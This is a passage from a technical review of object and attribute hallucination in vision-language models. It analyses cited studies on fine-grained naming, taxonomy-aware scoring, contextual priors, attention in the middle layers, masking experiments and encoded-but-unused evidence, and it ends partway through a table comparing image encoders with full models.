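Some evidence suggests that the language model's knowledge also affects how well a model recognizes exact kinds. On yes-or-no questions, LLaVA's accuracy varied from nearly 90% for some bird species to about 30% for others. Yu and colleagues found almost none of the species names in LLaVA's image-and-text training data, so they attribute the differences largely to what the language model had learned from text. However, CLIP's web captions probably also cover some birds better than others, and the experiment does not rule this out as a cause. Fine-tuning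 with equal numbers of pictures per species made accuracy consistently high.

When Ghosh and colleagues replaced the language model in LLaVA with a newer one, Qwen2-7B, fine-grained accuracy rose by 7.5 points and general accuracy by about as much, so a better language model helps overall but not especially with exact names. For open models of around 7 billion parameters, the explanation with the best experimental support is that the model fails to link visual details to names, since training the connector alone corrected most of the errors.

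### A bollard called a traffic light

Some objects in street scenes are easy to see but rarely appear in training data. *Seeing Clearly, Reasoning Confidently* (Hu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which LLaVA-1.5-7B describes a clearly visible bollard as a traffic light. Both are upright objects at the side of a road, and "traffic light" is by far the more familiar name.

Hu and colleagues tried to correct such errors without retraining the model. For each kind of object in CODA-LM, a collection of unusual driving scenes, they learned one vector that combined features from a stronger image encoder, DINOv3, with synonyms and descriptions written by a chatbot. A small added network then adjusted the visual tokens,

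V̂ = V + A(V, W)

where V contains the original tokens, W the object vectors and A an attention step that picks out the vectors relevant to each token. They also compared the picture with the object vectors directly and added the three best matches to the prompt as hints.

A GPT model scored the answers from 1 to 100 by their similarity to reference answers. These scores allow comparisons between versions, but they are not accuracy rates. The average score rose from 46.5 to 72.8 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, from 65.4 to 74.2 for InternVL3-8B, and from 67.9 to 75.4 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

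Adjusting LLaVA's visual tokens alone raised the score to 70.2, while adding the three hints alone gave 55.8 and listing every category in the prompt gave only 50.3. The unchanged language model could give much better answers once the visual tokens contained clearer category information, so LLaVA's difficulty was not mainly that the word "bollard" failed to come up. Because that information came partly from DINOv3, we cannot tell from this experiment whether CLIP had missed the detail or LLaVA had failed to link it to a name.

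It is also unclear how much of the gain depends on how rare the objects are. The score for barriers, one of the rarer groups, rose by 29.0 points, but the score for traffic cones, a more common one, rose by 30.4. The added network was trained on 10,727 question-and-answer pairs from the same collection, so it may have helped LLaVA produce the kind of answer that scores well on CODA-LM, as well as recognize objects such as bollards.

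### Scoring a finch

Whether a wrong exact name counts as a hallucination depends on the scoring rule. Suppose a photograph shows only a finch, and four models answer "finch", "bird", "sparrow" and "cat". Exact match accepts only "finch", so "bird" and "sparrow" score no better than "cat".

Snæbjarnarson, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy-Aware Evaluation of Vision-Language Models*, give partial credit with two measures that compare paths through a taxonomy:

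hierarchical precision = shared categories / categories on the answer's path

hierarchical recall = shared categories / categories on the true path

In a simple taxonomy, the true path for a finch is animal, bird, finch. The answer "bird" has the path animal, bird. Both categories are correct, so precision is 2/2, but they cover only two of the three true categories, so recall is 2/3. "Sparrow" gets animal and bird right but the last category wrong, so both measures are 2/3. "Cat", with the path animal, mammal, cat, shares only animal. The table also gives the F1 score, which combines precision and recall as in POPE, and the result of scoring each answer with a CHAIR-style synonym list that groups finches and sparrows under "bird".

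| Answer | Exact match | Hierarchical precision | Hierarchical recall | F1 | Synonym list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "finch" | Correct | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Correct |
| "bird" | Wrong | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 | Correct |
| "sparrow" | Wrong | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | Correct |
| "cat" | Wrong | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | Hallucinated |

The hierarchical scores depend on how finely the taxonomy is divided. If someone adds "songbird" between "bird" and the two species groups, "sparrow" shares three of four categories with the true answer, and its F1 rises to 0.75. "Bird" then covers only two of the four true categories, and its F1 falls to 0.67. The false answer, "sparrow", now scores higher than the true but less specific answer, "bird".

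Because of its synonym list, CHAIR misses the sparrow mistake, just as it misses a fire engine called a pickup. POPE's usual question, "Is there a bird in the image?", misses it too, and only a question about a sparrow would expose it. COCO's categories include "traffic light" but not "bollard", so if a model called a bollard a traffic light, CHAIR would count that as a hallucination unless the picture also had a real traffic light. It would ignore a traffic light called a bollard.

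### Specific answers and safe ones

A model can avoid most wrong exact names for birds by always answering "bird". Whether such a broad answer is enough depends on what the user needs. Ghosh and colleagues give the example of a blind person who asks whether a mushroom is safe to eat. Answering "a mushroom" would be correct but wouldn't help, and mistaking a destroying angel for a button mushroom could be fatal.

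Snæbjarnarson and colleagues found that this choice can reverse the ranking of models. On iNaturalist pictures, LLaVA came last of eight models by exact match but had high hierarchical precision, because its answers were broad and rarely wrong. GPT-4 led on exact match and recall, but Qwen-VL-Chat had higher precision because GPT-4 gave more specific names that were wrong. These rankings depend on converting free-text answers into taxonomy entries, which is imperfect. On 416 answers that the researchers had matched to entries by hand, their best method chose the exact entry for 47.1% and was often close on the rest.

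Asking for more detail usually makes a model more specific but less accurate. On the iNaturalist pictures, GPT-4 was the only model that improved on both measures with the right prompt. A prompt can also push a model towards a specific wrong name. When Yu and colleagues added a sentence suggesting the wrong bird species, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell from 71.5% to 28.7%, far below chance. On multiple-choice questions it fell only from 74.0% to 63.0%, perhaps because the model could compare the suggestion with the alternatives.

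Angheben and colleagues measure the trade with two numbers. Correctness is the share of answers that are not wrong. Specificity is the average level of detail among those answers, with 0.5 for a generic name and 1 for the exact one. They then combine the two:

score = 2 × specificity × correctness / (specificity + correctness)

A model that always says "bird" has a correctness of 1 and a specificity of 0.5, for a combined score of 0.67. A model that always names an exact species and is right half the time has a correctness of 0.5 and a specificity of 1, so it gets the same score. In half the pictures, though, the second model names a bird that isn't there. Hallucination rates are therefore hard to compare between models that answer at different levels of detail.

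A generic answer need not mean that the model lacks the exact name. When Angheben and colleagues let Qwen2.5-VL-7B answer 64 times and kept the best answer for each picture, both correctness and specificity rose well above the results of a single try. They conclude that the model has much of the knowledge it needs. But 64 tries leave plenty of room for luck. A model that guessed at random among 30 kinds of finch would hit the right one at least once with a probability of

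1 − (29/30)⁶⁴ = 0.89

Their training experiment is better evidence. For each picture, the model produced several answers, and the most specific correct one set the standard for the reward. If that answer was "bird", then "bird" still earned the reward, so the training did not encourage the model to invent a species. They trained the model only on birds and tested it on other kinds of object, including cars and aircraft. Its answers became considerably more specific without becoming less correct. Pictures of birds cannot have taught it the names of aircraft, so it must already have been able to produce some of those names but given broader ones instead.

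## How does an unsettled category become a hallucinated object?

A model that recognises a finch only as a bird can correctly write "bird", and it could likewise write "dish" for the blurred object on the kitchen shelf. But captions often contain a more specific noun, and the image may not show whether the object is a bowl or a plate. A common explanation is that the image region supplies features that both objects share, and the model uses the context to choose between them. A small calculation shows how this could work.

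### A plate, a bowl and a blur

Suppose every vector has three parts. One stands for what plates and bowls share, such as roundness and glaze, one for what only bowls have, and one for what only plates have. In that order, the vectors for the two words are

plate = (0.8, 0, 0.6)

bowl = (0.8, 0.6, 0)

We score how well a region matches a word by multiplying their vectors part by part and adding the results. A region that clearly shows a plate has the same vector as "plate", so it scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 1.00 for "plate" and 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for "bowl". The score for "bowl" is fairly high even though the region contains nothing specific to bowls, but it is well below the score for "plate".

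Blurring the region until only the shared part is left gives (1, 0, 0). This matches both words at 0.8, so the visual evidence is tied. The model can break the tie with its contextual prior, which is its expectation that an object is present because it usually accompanies the scene or the words so far. If the caption has just mentioned soup, the prior favors "bowl".

The probabilities in the table come from multiplying each match by 10 to get a score, adding 1 to the score for "bowl" when the context favours it, and applying softmax to the scores. The factor of 10 is arbitrary and sets how sharply the model separates the words.

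| Region | Vector | Match with "plate" | Match with "bowl" | Chance of "bowl", neutral context | Chance of "bowl", favourable context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear plate | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 1.00 | 0.64 | 3% | 7% |
| Faint trace of a plate | (1, 0, 0.1) | 0.86 | 0.80 | 35% | 60% |
| Blur | (1, 0, 0) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 50% | 73% |

The same context barely affects the result for the clear plate but determines it in the other two cases. With the faint trace, it even overrides visual evidence that slightly favours the right word. If the object is a plate, the caption now mentions a bowl that isn't there. "Dish" would have been safer, and with the vector (1, 0, 0) it would match the blurred region at 1.0.

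The idea that context contributes to hallucination is older than the research on image regions. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2023) links hallucinated objects to frequent co-occurrence with other objects, uncertainty about the word, and a late position in the description. It measures uncertainty as −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the word, so a word at 0.9 scores 0.11 and a word at 0.3 scores 1.20. Hallucinated objects mostly had high scores. But a word can have a low probability because the region is blurred or because several nouns would fit the sentence, and the score doesn't show which is the cause.

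### What overlapping word vectors explain

The 0.64 match between a clear plate and the word "bowl" is an example of what *Disentangling Hallucinations* (Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues, 2026) calls linear semantic leakage. The paper studies saliency maps, heat maps that mark the parts of a picture a model associates with a word. These maps often highlight a dog when the word is "cat".

Their explanation starts by splitting one word's vector into a part that points along another word's vector and a remainder r at right angles to it:

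bowl = cos(θ) · plate + r

Here θ is the angle between the two word vectors. If the saliency map V depends linearly on the word vector, it splits in the same way:

V(bowl) = cos(θ) · V(plate) + V(r)

In the toy example, cos(θ) is 0.64, so the map for "bowl" contains the map for "plate" at 64% strength. The rest of the "bowl" map contributes nothing for the clear plate, so the plate's entire match with "bowl" is leakage.

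Real word vectors overlap about as much. Bilgiç and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.59 and a minimum of 0.10 across all pairs of the 1,000 ImageNet category names. But most of these pairs name objects that look little alike, so nearly all the names probably share part of this overlap. That shared part would raise every match score without favouring any particular noun.

The overlap also predicts wrong highlighting only weakly. Their correlation ranged from 0.18 to 0.35 depending on the saliency method, so overlap accounted for about 3 to 12% of the variation.

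The experiments used CLIP, SigLIP and the image generator Stable Diffusion 2, none of which generate text. LLaVA-1.5, which does generate text, takes only the image encoder from CLIP, not its word vectors, and its 32 language-model layers are far from linear. Leakage alone would also not produce the wrong noun, since "plate" still scores higher than "bowl", by 1.00 to 0.64. The error needs a blurred region or a strong context as well.

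There is also direct evidence that the encoder's matching errors do not pass straight into the text. *A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested CLIP on choosing between a sentence naming a present object and one naming an absent object. CLIP chose correctly 83.3% of the time on POPE's random set, where LLaVA reached 91.3% accuracy. Conversely, *NoLan* (2026) reports that LLaVA-1.5's encoder can usually detect whether an object is present when the full model hallucinates.

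In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Adaptively Constraining Information Flow*, Bai, Guo and colleagues (2025) studied a later point, where visual tokens enter the language model. They compared these tokens with the language model's own word vectors and found that hallucination correlated strongly with how smoothly the similarities were spread over the vocabulary. They attribute hallucination to overconfidence in irrelevant visual features. The toy example of the blurred plate covers only errors that start from a tie, but a region can also match the wrong word too strongly.

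### Two stages in the middle layers

In *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied how visual information reaches the noun. They had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 2,000 COCO photographs in detail, which yielded 4,397 real and 1,842 hallucinated object words. For each word, they measured how much of the model's attention went to the visual tokens as it produced the word.

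Attention to the image stayed high from layer 5 to layer 26, a range that Jiang and colleagues divide into two stages. In layers 5 to 18, which they call visual information enrichment, the position that produces the word collects information from the image, but the logit lens mostly returns words unrelated to the patches. In layers 19 to 26, which they call semantic refinement, the patches decode to words that fit them, and the attention steps raise the score of the correct noun much more than in the earlier stage.

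The boundary may depend partly on the choice of lens, since LatentLens found meaningful words in early visual tokens where the logit lens could not. The supplement to *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models* also describes the choice of layer ranges as somewhat subjective.

The attention measurements don't depend on the lens. Summed over layers 5 to 18, the image's share of attention averaged 1.70 for real objects and 1.25 for hallucinated ones, or about 12% and 9% per layer. With more than 6,000 words in the sample, the difference is certainly not due to chance, but it may not be specific to hallucination. Hallucinated objects tend to come late in a description, when there is more text to attend to, and Jiang and colleagues didn't match words by position when they compared the averages.

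Their intervention is better evidence that these layers matter. Strengthening attention to the image in layers 5 to 18 lowered the share of objects that were hallucinated from 15.6% to 6.7%, while doing the same in layers 19 to 26 lowered it only to 14.3%.

Jiang and colleagues also looked at individual attention heads. The heads they display mostly focus on the object when it is real, but on several different things when it is hallucinated. When LLaVA-1.5-7B hallucinated cars in a beach scene, for example, the heads focused on a tree, a person and a tent. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the model mixes features of several objects into one that isn't there.

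The toy example shows how mixing could do this even if every region is perfectly clear. Suppose the heads read equally from n different kinds of dish, each with the same shared part and its own distinctive part. In the average, the shared part stays at 0.8, but each distinctive part shrinks to 0.6/n. A dish that is present then matches its name at 0.64 + 0.36/n, and an absent one matches at 0.64, so the lead is

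0.36 / n

The lead falls from 0.36 with one dish to 0.09 with four, at which point the favourable context from the table, worth 0.1 on this scale, is enough to put an absent dish ahead.

This explanation only works for objects that resemble one another, and a tree, a person and a tent have little in common with a car. The evidence from the heads is also thin. It consists of example heat maps, which in the supplement show four of the 448 heads in those layers for each word, and Jiang and colleagues present the mixing as speculation. An absent object has no region in the image for the heads to converge on, so their attention could scatter whenever the model names something that isn't there, whatever the cause.

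### Equal attention, different readings

In *Same Attention, Different Truths*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on 500 COCO photographs. They found that attention to the image dominates in layers 20 to 27 as the model produces an object word, and that the amount in those layers is about the same for real and hallucinated objects. They use these results to argue against the simple explanation that a model hallucinates because it stops attending to the image.

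This seems to conflict with the difference Jiang and colleagues found, but their result comes from layers 5 to 18. The supplement to *Same Attention, Different Truths* describes the curves for real and hallucinated objects as highly similar in four models, including Qwen2-VL-7B, but it plots them on a scale from 0 to 1, where a gap between 9% and 12% would be easy to miss. Both results can be right, since hallucinated objects may get slightly less attention in the earlier layers and an equal amount later.

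Wang and colleagues then applied the logit lens to the visual tokens that received the most attention. When the model wrote "suitcase" for a real suitcase, those tokens decoded to "suit" and "lug", presumably from "suitcase" and "luggage". When it hallucinated a cell phone, it attended to a blurry patch on the ground whose tokens did not decode to anything like a phone.

In other examples, the attended region decoded to a different object from the hallucinated one. For a hallucinated handbag, LLaVA-1.5-7B attended to folds of clothing or small shadows, which decoded to "bottle". For a hallucinated bicycle, it attended to distant grass or blurry textures, which decoded to "truck" or "motor". For a microwave hallucinated in a kitchen, the attended region correctly decoded to "vent".

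### The masking test

Wang and colleagues tested whether the attended region causes the hallucination by covering that region in the photograph and having the model write a new description. To locate the region for each hallucinated word, they averaged the attention to each visual token over layers 20 to 27 and selected the tokens with the highest averages.

If the word disappeared, they attributed the hallucination to visual uncertainty, meaning that it depended on an ambiguous region. If the word remained and the model's attention moved elsewhere, they attributed the hallucination to the contextual prior. "Handbag" disappeared and "microwave" remained. Across the 500 photographs, they attributed about twice as many hallucinations to visual uncertainty as to the contextual prior.

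The toy example shows that this split is imprecise. Suppose the model names an object only if its total score exceeds 5, the score for ending the sentence. The blurred region adds 8 to the score for "bowl" and the context adds 1, for a total of 9. Masking the region leaves 1, so the model no longer names a bowl. It would still name a microwave with 7 points from the kitchen context, whichever region was masked. A vase with 4.5 points from the context and 1 from the region drops from 5.5 to 4.5 after masking. The model no longer names it, so it counts as visual uncertainty, even though most of its score came from context.

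Conversely, a visual error can be counted as a contextual one. If a kitchen has two ambiguous corners and one is masked, the model can move its attention to the other and still name the object. Missing labels also inflate the count of contextual errors, because the model will often still name a real object that CHAIR wrongly flags after the mask is applied. The supplement's examples of a contextual prior include an oven in a photograph of a woman cooking at a stove, where a real oven is at least plausible.

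### Would any mask have done the same?

Masking part of a picture can change more of the description than the hallucinated word. In the handbag example, the original caption mentioned a blue shirt, one parked car and the handbag. After masking, the caption mentioned two cars but no shirt or handbag. Some hallucinated words would presumably disappear after any small change to the picture.

The obvious control is to mask equally large regions at random, but Wang and colleagues report no such test. It could change the ratio a lot. Suppose a random mask removed 30% of the hallucinations. The targeted mask removed about 67%, so among the 70% that a random mask would leave in place, it would account for

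(0.67 − 0.30) / 0.70 = 0.53

The ratio would then be close to 1 to 1.

Random changes do little to stop a model from naming real objects, as Neo and colleagues' experiments showed. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) found the same in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models* when LLaVA-1.5-7B listed the objects in COCO photographs. The model named the target object 58% of the time with all visual tokens present, 19% when the object's own tokens were removed, and 57% when the same number of random tokens were removed instead. A random mask is therefore unlikely to disrupt words with solid visual support, but hallucinated words may be easier to disrupt.

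Che, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EAZY*, provide the closest comparison for hallucinated words. They collected 200 COCO photographs that consistently made models hallucinate. For each hallucinated object, they zeroed out the visual tokens with the highest attention. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, zeroing out five tokens removed 74% of the hallucinated objects. Zeroing out eight removed about 80%, but only 10% of the real objects.

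The difference is large, but real objects often cover far more than eight tokens, so much of the evidence for them remains. The few real objects that disappeared were mostly small or near the edge of the picture.

Che and colleagues also tried other replacements for the five tokens. Replacing them with an average token removed 67% of the hallucinated objects, compared with 63% for a token from a random place in the picture and 61% for a neighbouring token. The random version still replaces the attended tokens, so it isn't the missing control, which would replace different tokens.

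The result for neighbouring tokens fits the visual explanation least well. Neo and colleagues' ablations showed that neighbours hold much of the same information about a small object. If the content of a blurred region caused the hallucination, replacing its tokens with similar neighbouring ones should often leave the error in place. The replacement instead removed 61% of the errors, which suggests that many hallucinated words disappear after even a modest disturbance.

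In a pilot study for *Do You Keep an Eye on What I Ask?* (2025), masking a quarter of the image that was irrelevant to the question also improved the models' answers. Lowering the resolution of the objects made the answers worse, which supports the role of visual ambiguity.

### Holding the text fixed

A mask can also change the words that come before the noun. If the new caption no longer mentions a kitchen, "microwave" loses the support of that context as well as its image region. Keeping the earlier words fixed and measuring how the probability of the next word changes avoids this problem.

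In *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts*, Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026) covered the most-attended 30% of the picture with grey and recalculated the probability of the same word after the same text. They tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL-2.5-4B, and compared this mask with masks of equal size in random places, in the centre and over the least-attended areas. Masking the most-attended area was the most useful for telling real objects from hallucinated ones, so the mask's location matters. But they judged the masks by detector performance, which doesn't show how many hallucinations a random mask would remove.

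They report that hallucinated words typically lost less probability than real ones. This is compatible with the finding that two-thirds of hallucinations depend on the attended region if hallucinated words start with a smaller lead over their closest rivals. For example, a hallucinated word that falls from 0.40 to 0.30 disappears from the caption if its closest rival stays at 0.35. A real word that falls from 0.95 to 0.60 stays, though it lost far more probability. Whether a word disappears therefore depends on both its initial lead and how much it relied on the region.

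*Revisit What You See* (2025) reports a more drastic test that removed all the visual tokens but kept the caption up to the hallucinated word. Across 190 such words, the average probability score for hallucinated objects fell only from 36.4 with the image to 35.2 without it, so the preceding text was nearly enough to produce the wrong noun. Objects that were in the picture scored lower in both cases, at 32.0 and 30.3.

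This is a serious problem for a purely visual explanation of the 2 to 1 ratio. It suggests that masking removes some hallucinations by changing the text that leads up to them. There could still be a visual cause earlier on, since the model generated that text with access to the picture, and an ambiguous region could have influenced it.

Wang and colleagues' results also don't match each other. When they applied masking alone to every hallucination they detected, the hallucinated share of objects in LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions fell from 20.4% to 13.9%. Their detector finds about 80% of hallucinated words. If masking removed two-thirds of those and changed nothing else, about 9.5 of the original 20.4 hallucinations per hundred objects would remain, or about 11% of the remaining objects. The new captions probably introduced some hallucinations or lost some real objects.

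The ratio is best taken as a measure of fragility. About two-thirds of LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucinated objects disappear when the most-attended patches are removed, but an unknown part of that effect comes from the general disturbance, so the share that depends on an ambiguous region is probably lower.

### Where the wrong name comes from

When the attended region does not decode to "handbag", the model may have chosen that name later, at the position where it writes the word. The toy example works this way, since the blurred region never contains the part specific to bowls. On this account, the image region leaves the category unsettled, and the language model settles it by writing a noun.

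The lens readings fit this account but don't establish it. Wang and colleagues used only the top word for each visual token, so "handbag" would not appear if it ranked just below "bottle". The lens may also fail to recover the name at all. In Qwen2-VL-7B, Wang and colleagues could decode meaningful words only in the last one or two layers.

In some cases the wrong name is clearly present in a region's visual tokens before the model writes anything. Che and colleagues gave a model a photograph of a fruit stand, and it described apples and oranges that weren't there. Three visual tokens on a papaya decoded to those words. When the researchers replaced the three tokens with zeros, the model stopped mentioning apples and oranges and correctly mentioned kiwis.

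Such cases seem to be the minority in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Wang and colleagues' detector flags a word as hallucinated when none of the three most-attended tokens decodes to that word or a similar one. It misses about a fifth of hallucinated words, so at most about a fifth had a match among those three tokens. The rest include words for regions like the handbag's shadows, where the lens showed a different wrong object, and the vent, where the correct identity was readable but the model wrote "microwave."

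## Is the identity missing, or present and unused?

When LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote "microwave" for a region that decoded to "vent", its internal vectors contained the evidence for the correct answer, but the model did not use it. When it invented a handbag from shadows or folds of clothing, the evidence seems to have been missing from the vectors, although failing to decode it never proves that it is absent. A better image encoder might prevent the handbag error but would probably do little about the microwave error.

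Several studies conclude that most errors come from unused evidence. Few of them counted invented objects, however.

### An estimate of 84%

*Encoded but Unused* provides the most direct count. It uses photographs from Visual Attributes in the Wild (VAW), a collection in which annotators recorded attributes that each object has and some that it lacks. Each question named an object in the photograph and asked the model to choose its colour, material or shape from a list of options, such as 11 colours. LLaVA-1.6-7B got 39.2% of the questions wrong.

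For each wrong answer, two small classifiers tested whether the visual tokens supported the right one. The first combined VELens's scores for the right attribute from all the layers, and the second tested for evidence of the object itself. An error counts as unused evidence only if both results are positive. The best version, which used attention weights instead of word ranks for the object, reached an AUC of 0.95 for LLaVA-1.6-7B and 0.91 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

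By this count, unused evidence accounts for 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's.

### How the lower bound works

Since the classifiers make mistakes, the researchers also calculated a lower bound. They added noise to the object in each picture and ran the classifiers again. Let m be the share of errors in which the classifiers find no evidence in the original picture, and n the share in which they find none after the noise. Then

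unused share ≥ 1 − m / n

For LLaVA, m is 15.6% and the bound is 77.5%, which implies

n = 0.156 / (1 − 0.775) = 0.69

So with noise, the classifiers found no evidence in about 69% of the errors. For Qwen, the bound is 61.0%, which implies about 77%.

To derive the bound, let q be the share of errors in which the evidence is truly missing, and c the share of those that the classifiers correctly label as having none. Then m is at least c × q, so q is at most m / c. Because c cannot be observed directly, the bound relies on the assumption that c is at least n. For LLaVA, this means assuming that the classifiers correctly label missing evidence at least 69% of the time.

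The assumption has some support. The noise was heavy, but people could still recognise the object, so some evidence remained. With no evidence left, the classifiers should report "none" more often. When the noise was raised from 30% to 90%, they found evidence in only 10.4% of LLaVA's errors, although the background was still visible, so the background alone rarely causes a false detection.

But noise also hides the kind of object. In an ordinary picture, a token could represent a banana without carrying colour information, and Chen and colleagues' greyscale test showed that a probe can predict yellow from that. The probe's output could then be mistaken for evidence that the model registered the colour. This matters less for errors than for correct answers, since a model relying on the typical colour would often have answered "yellow" itself. Still, it is a known problem with probes. In *Decodable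 Is Not Grounded*, Liao, Shen and Cao (2026) replaced pictures with a grey blank in tests of spatial reasoning. In the models they studied, the information about vertical position that probes had decoded was a default that did not depend on the picture.

The conclusion that most of LLaVA's errors reflect unused evidence is fairly robust to lower values of c. If c were 0.5, the bound would fall to 69%, and it would stay above 50% as long as c exceeded 0.31. The conclusion is less robust for Qwen, whose bound falls below 50% once c drops below 0.6.

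### What counts as evidence

The labels are a separate problem. The researchers merged 61 colour terms into 11, so beige and cream became white, off-white became grey and tan became brown. A model that calls a beige sofa brown is therefore marked wrong. The colour classifier was trained on the same labels, so it may well classify the sofa as white, and a difference in wording would then be counted as evidence that the model had but didn't use.

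The classifiers also don't test whether the right answer ranks above the wrong one. Suppose a traffic light is red, the model answers "green", and green ranks first and red second in the tokens. Red still outranks about nine in ten of the other colours, which could be enough for a positive result. Some of the "unused" evidence may therefore have supported two answers almost equally.

Every question concerns an attribute of an object that is in the picture, so none of these errors is an object hallucination. The researchers suggest extending VELens to questions like "Is there a bicycle in the image?" but did not test this. That would be a different kind of measurement, because if the picture has no bicycle, no patch contains positive evidence for the answer "no", and the model has to infer it from finding only weak evidence for "bicycle" in every patch.

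*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) tested models on pictures that contradict expectations, such as a blue banana. When a model called the banana yellow, its vectors encoded "blue" almost as strongly as when it answered correctly. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, the encoding was stronger when the answer was wrong. This is good evidence that models can encode a colour correctly and still name the wrong one. However, the same limit applies here, because the banana's category was never in doubt.

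### Does the picture cause a false "yes"?

In *When Visual Signals Mislead*, Zhang, Zhan and Wang (2026) also used VAW. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-3B, InternVL3.5-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B questions such as whether a jacket was leather. They analysed 10,791 cases in which the correct answer was "no", and concluded that false "yes" answers come from the visual signal, not the language model's priors.

They calculated two scores for each question:

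s_image = logit(yes | picture) − logit(no | picture)

s_blank = logit(yes | grey blank) − logit(no | grey blank)

They call the first the visual signal and the second the language prior. The rank correlation between the visual signal and errors was 0.755 for Qwen, 0.760 for InternVL and 0.835 for LLaVA. For the language prior it was only 0.07 to 0.18.

This comparison is circular. The model says "yes" when s_image is positive, and every "yes" in this set is an error, so the sign of the "visual signal" is simply the model's answer. When a score separates errors perfectly from correct answers, its rank correlation with them depends only on the error rate p:

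ρ = √(3p(1 − p))

Across the study's three kinds of attribute (colour, material and state), Qwen wrongly answered "yes" to 25.5% of the questions. The formula gives √(3 × 0.255 × 0.745) = 0.755. For InternVL and LLaVA, with error rates of 26.0% and 36.7%, it gives 0.760 and 0.835. These are exactly the reported correlations, so the correlations contain no information beyond the error rates.

The "visual signal" also includes the language prior. Suppose the model's score for "yes" is +2 with a blank image and +1 with the real picture. The model still wrongly answers "yes" because of the prior, and the visual signal is positive even though the picture lowered the score. The difference s_image − s_blank would isolate the picture's contribution better. Zhang and colleagues derive this difference but don't use it in this comparison.

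Their second test has a similar flaw. They found 278 cases in which the blank favoured "yes" and the real picture favoured "no", and report that the models hallucinated in none of them. But a case entered this group only if s_image was negative, meaning the model had answered "no", so the 0% error rate follows from the selection. The cases do show that a picture can overcome a prior. Measuring how often it fails to would also require the cases in which the blank favoured "yes" and the model still said "yes" after receiving the picture.

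The weak correlation between the blank score and errors isn't circular, and it is evidence against a simple habit of saying "yes" to certain attributes. But a grey blank shows no scene, such as a kitchen or street, so the score can't measure a contextual prior. The prior also seems to matter for colour. Colour words with higher blank scores had more false "yes" answers (a correlation of 0.42, against 0.03 for materials), and subtracting a multiple of the blank score reduced false "yes" answers about colour by 11 to 17 percentage points. Much of that reduction came from fewer "yes" answers overall, since Qwen's accuracy on colour rose only from 73.9% to 75.1%.

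### Materials in the last layers

Materials behaved differently. Qwen wrongly said "yes" to 44.4% of the questions about rubber, 41.9% of those about paper and 26.0% of those about leather, although the blank score for these words didn't favour "yes". The rate for steel was 45.5%, but 18 of the 20 objects it wrongly accepted as steel were visibly metallic, and the rate falls to 4.5% if those 18 aren't counted as errors.

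To find where the problem starts, Zhang and colleagues used the logit lens to compute the yes-minus-no score at each of Qwen's 36 language-model layers. For each word, they divided the size of the average score by its spread:

SNR = |mean score| / standard deviation

For rubber, paper and leather, this ratio fell from about 35 near layer 17 to below 0.9 at the last layer. For words with few errors, it stayed around 2 to 4. They conclude that information about these materials is present in the middle layers and is lost in the last ones.

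A ratio of 35 is suspicious, though, because it means the score was almost the same for every picture. That would also happen if the model had not yet begun computing the answer by layer 17. The ratio might then fall because the score starts to depend on the picture. The ratio can't show whether the score separates leather jackets from denim ones.

A trained probe at layer 28 gives better evidence. Using it in place of the model's own answer reduced false "yes" answers about materials by 10.8 points and raised false "no" answers by 5.6 points. Part of this is a shift towards "no", but false "yes" answers fell about twice as much as false "no" answers rose, which suggests that layer 28 held some information about material that the final answer didn't use. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether this information is lost because of the last layers themselves or because of too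 little training on materials.

### A lamp, or a lamp and a dog

The wording of a question can also determine whether a model uses its evidence. In a small 2026 experiment with 39 pictures, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" to every question about an absent object, such as a lamp in a picture of a dog. When the question named both objects and asked which was in the picture, it chose correctly in 38 of 39 cases with one order of the names and 37 with the other.

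The Jacobian lens, which reads the model's internal states, ranked the names of visible objects at a median of 16th among 32,000 vocabulary entries, compared with 111th for the absent object named in the question and 430th for absent objects not named in it. The plain logit lens also separated present objects from absent ones, so this result doesn't depend on the newer Jacobian lens.

Suppose the evidence is worth 5 points for the dog and 3 for the lamp, and the model says "yes" to any object that scores above 2. It will say "yes" to the lamp, but it will still choose the dog over the lamp, because choosing only requires comparing the two scores. To answer the yes-or-no question correctly for both objects, the model needs a threshold between the two scores.

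In this experiment the threshold was clearly in the wrong place, since the model also said "yes" all 39 times when the object was present. LLaVA-1.5-7B doesn't normally behave this way. In Jayakumar and Thilak's POPE results, it said "yes" for only 3 to 12% of absent objects. A likely reason for the difference is that the experiment put the question before the picture, the reverse of the usual order. Putting the question first also lets the visual tokens attend to the word "lamp", which would explain why naming the lamp improved its rank. The experiment shows that a model can have usable evidence and still say "yes", but it doesn't show that the model's ordinary hallucinations arise this way.

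### Encoders that outperform their models

Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, compared vision-language models against their own image encoders on six tasks that need almost no outside knowledge. In the matching tasks, one picture has a marked point, and the model must choose which of four points in a second picture corresponds to it. To test the encoder alone, they chose the option whose patch vector was most similar to that of the marked point. The table shows accuracy for CLIP and DINOv2, each alone and connected to the language model Vicuna v1.5.

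| Task | CLIP alone | Model with CLIP | Same model, blank picture | DINOv2 alone | Model with DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same part of two similar objects | 38.4% | 29.7% | 29.8% | 53.6% | 22.5% |
| Same point in two views | 53.2% | 18.1% | 24.5% | 81.9% | 17.0% |
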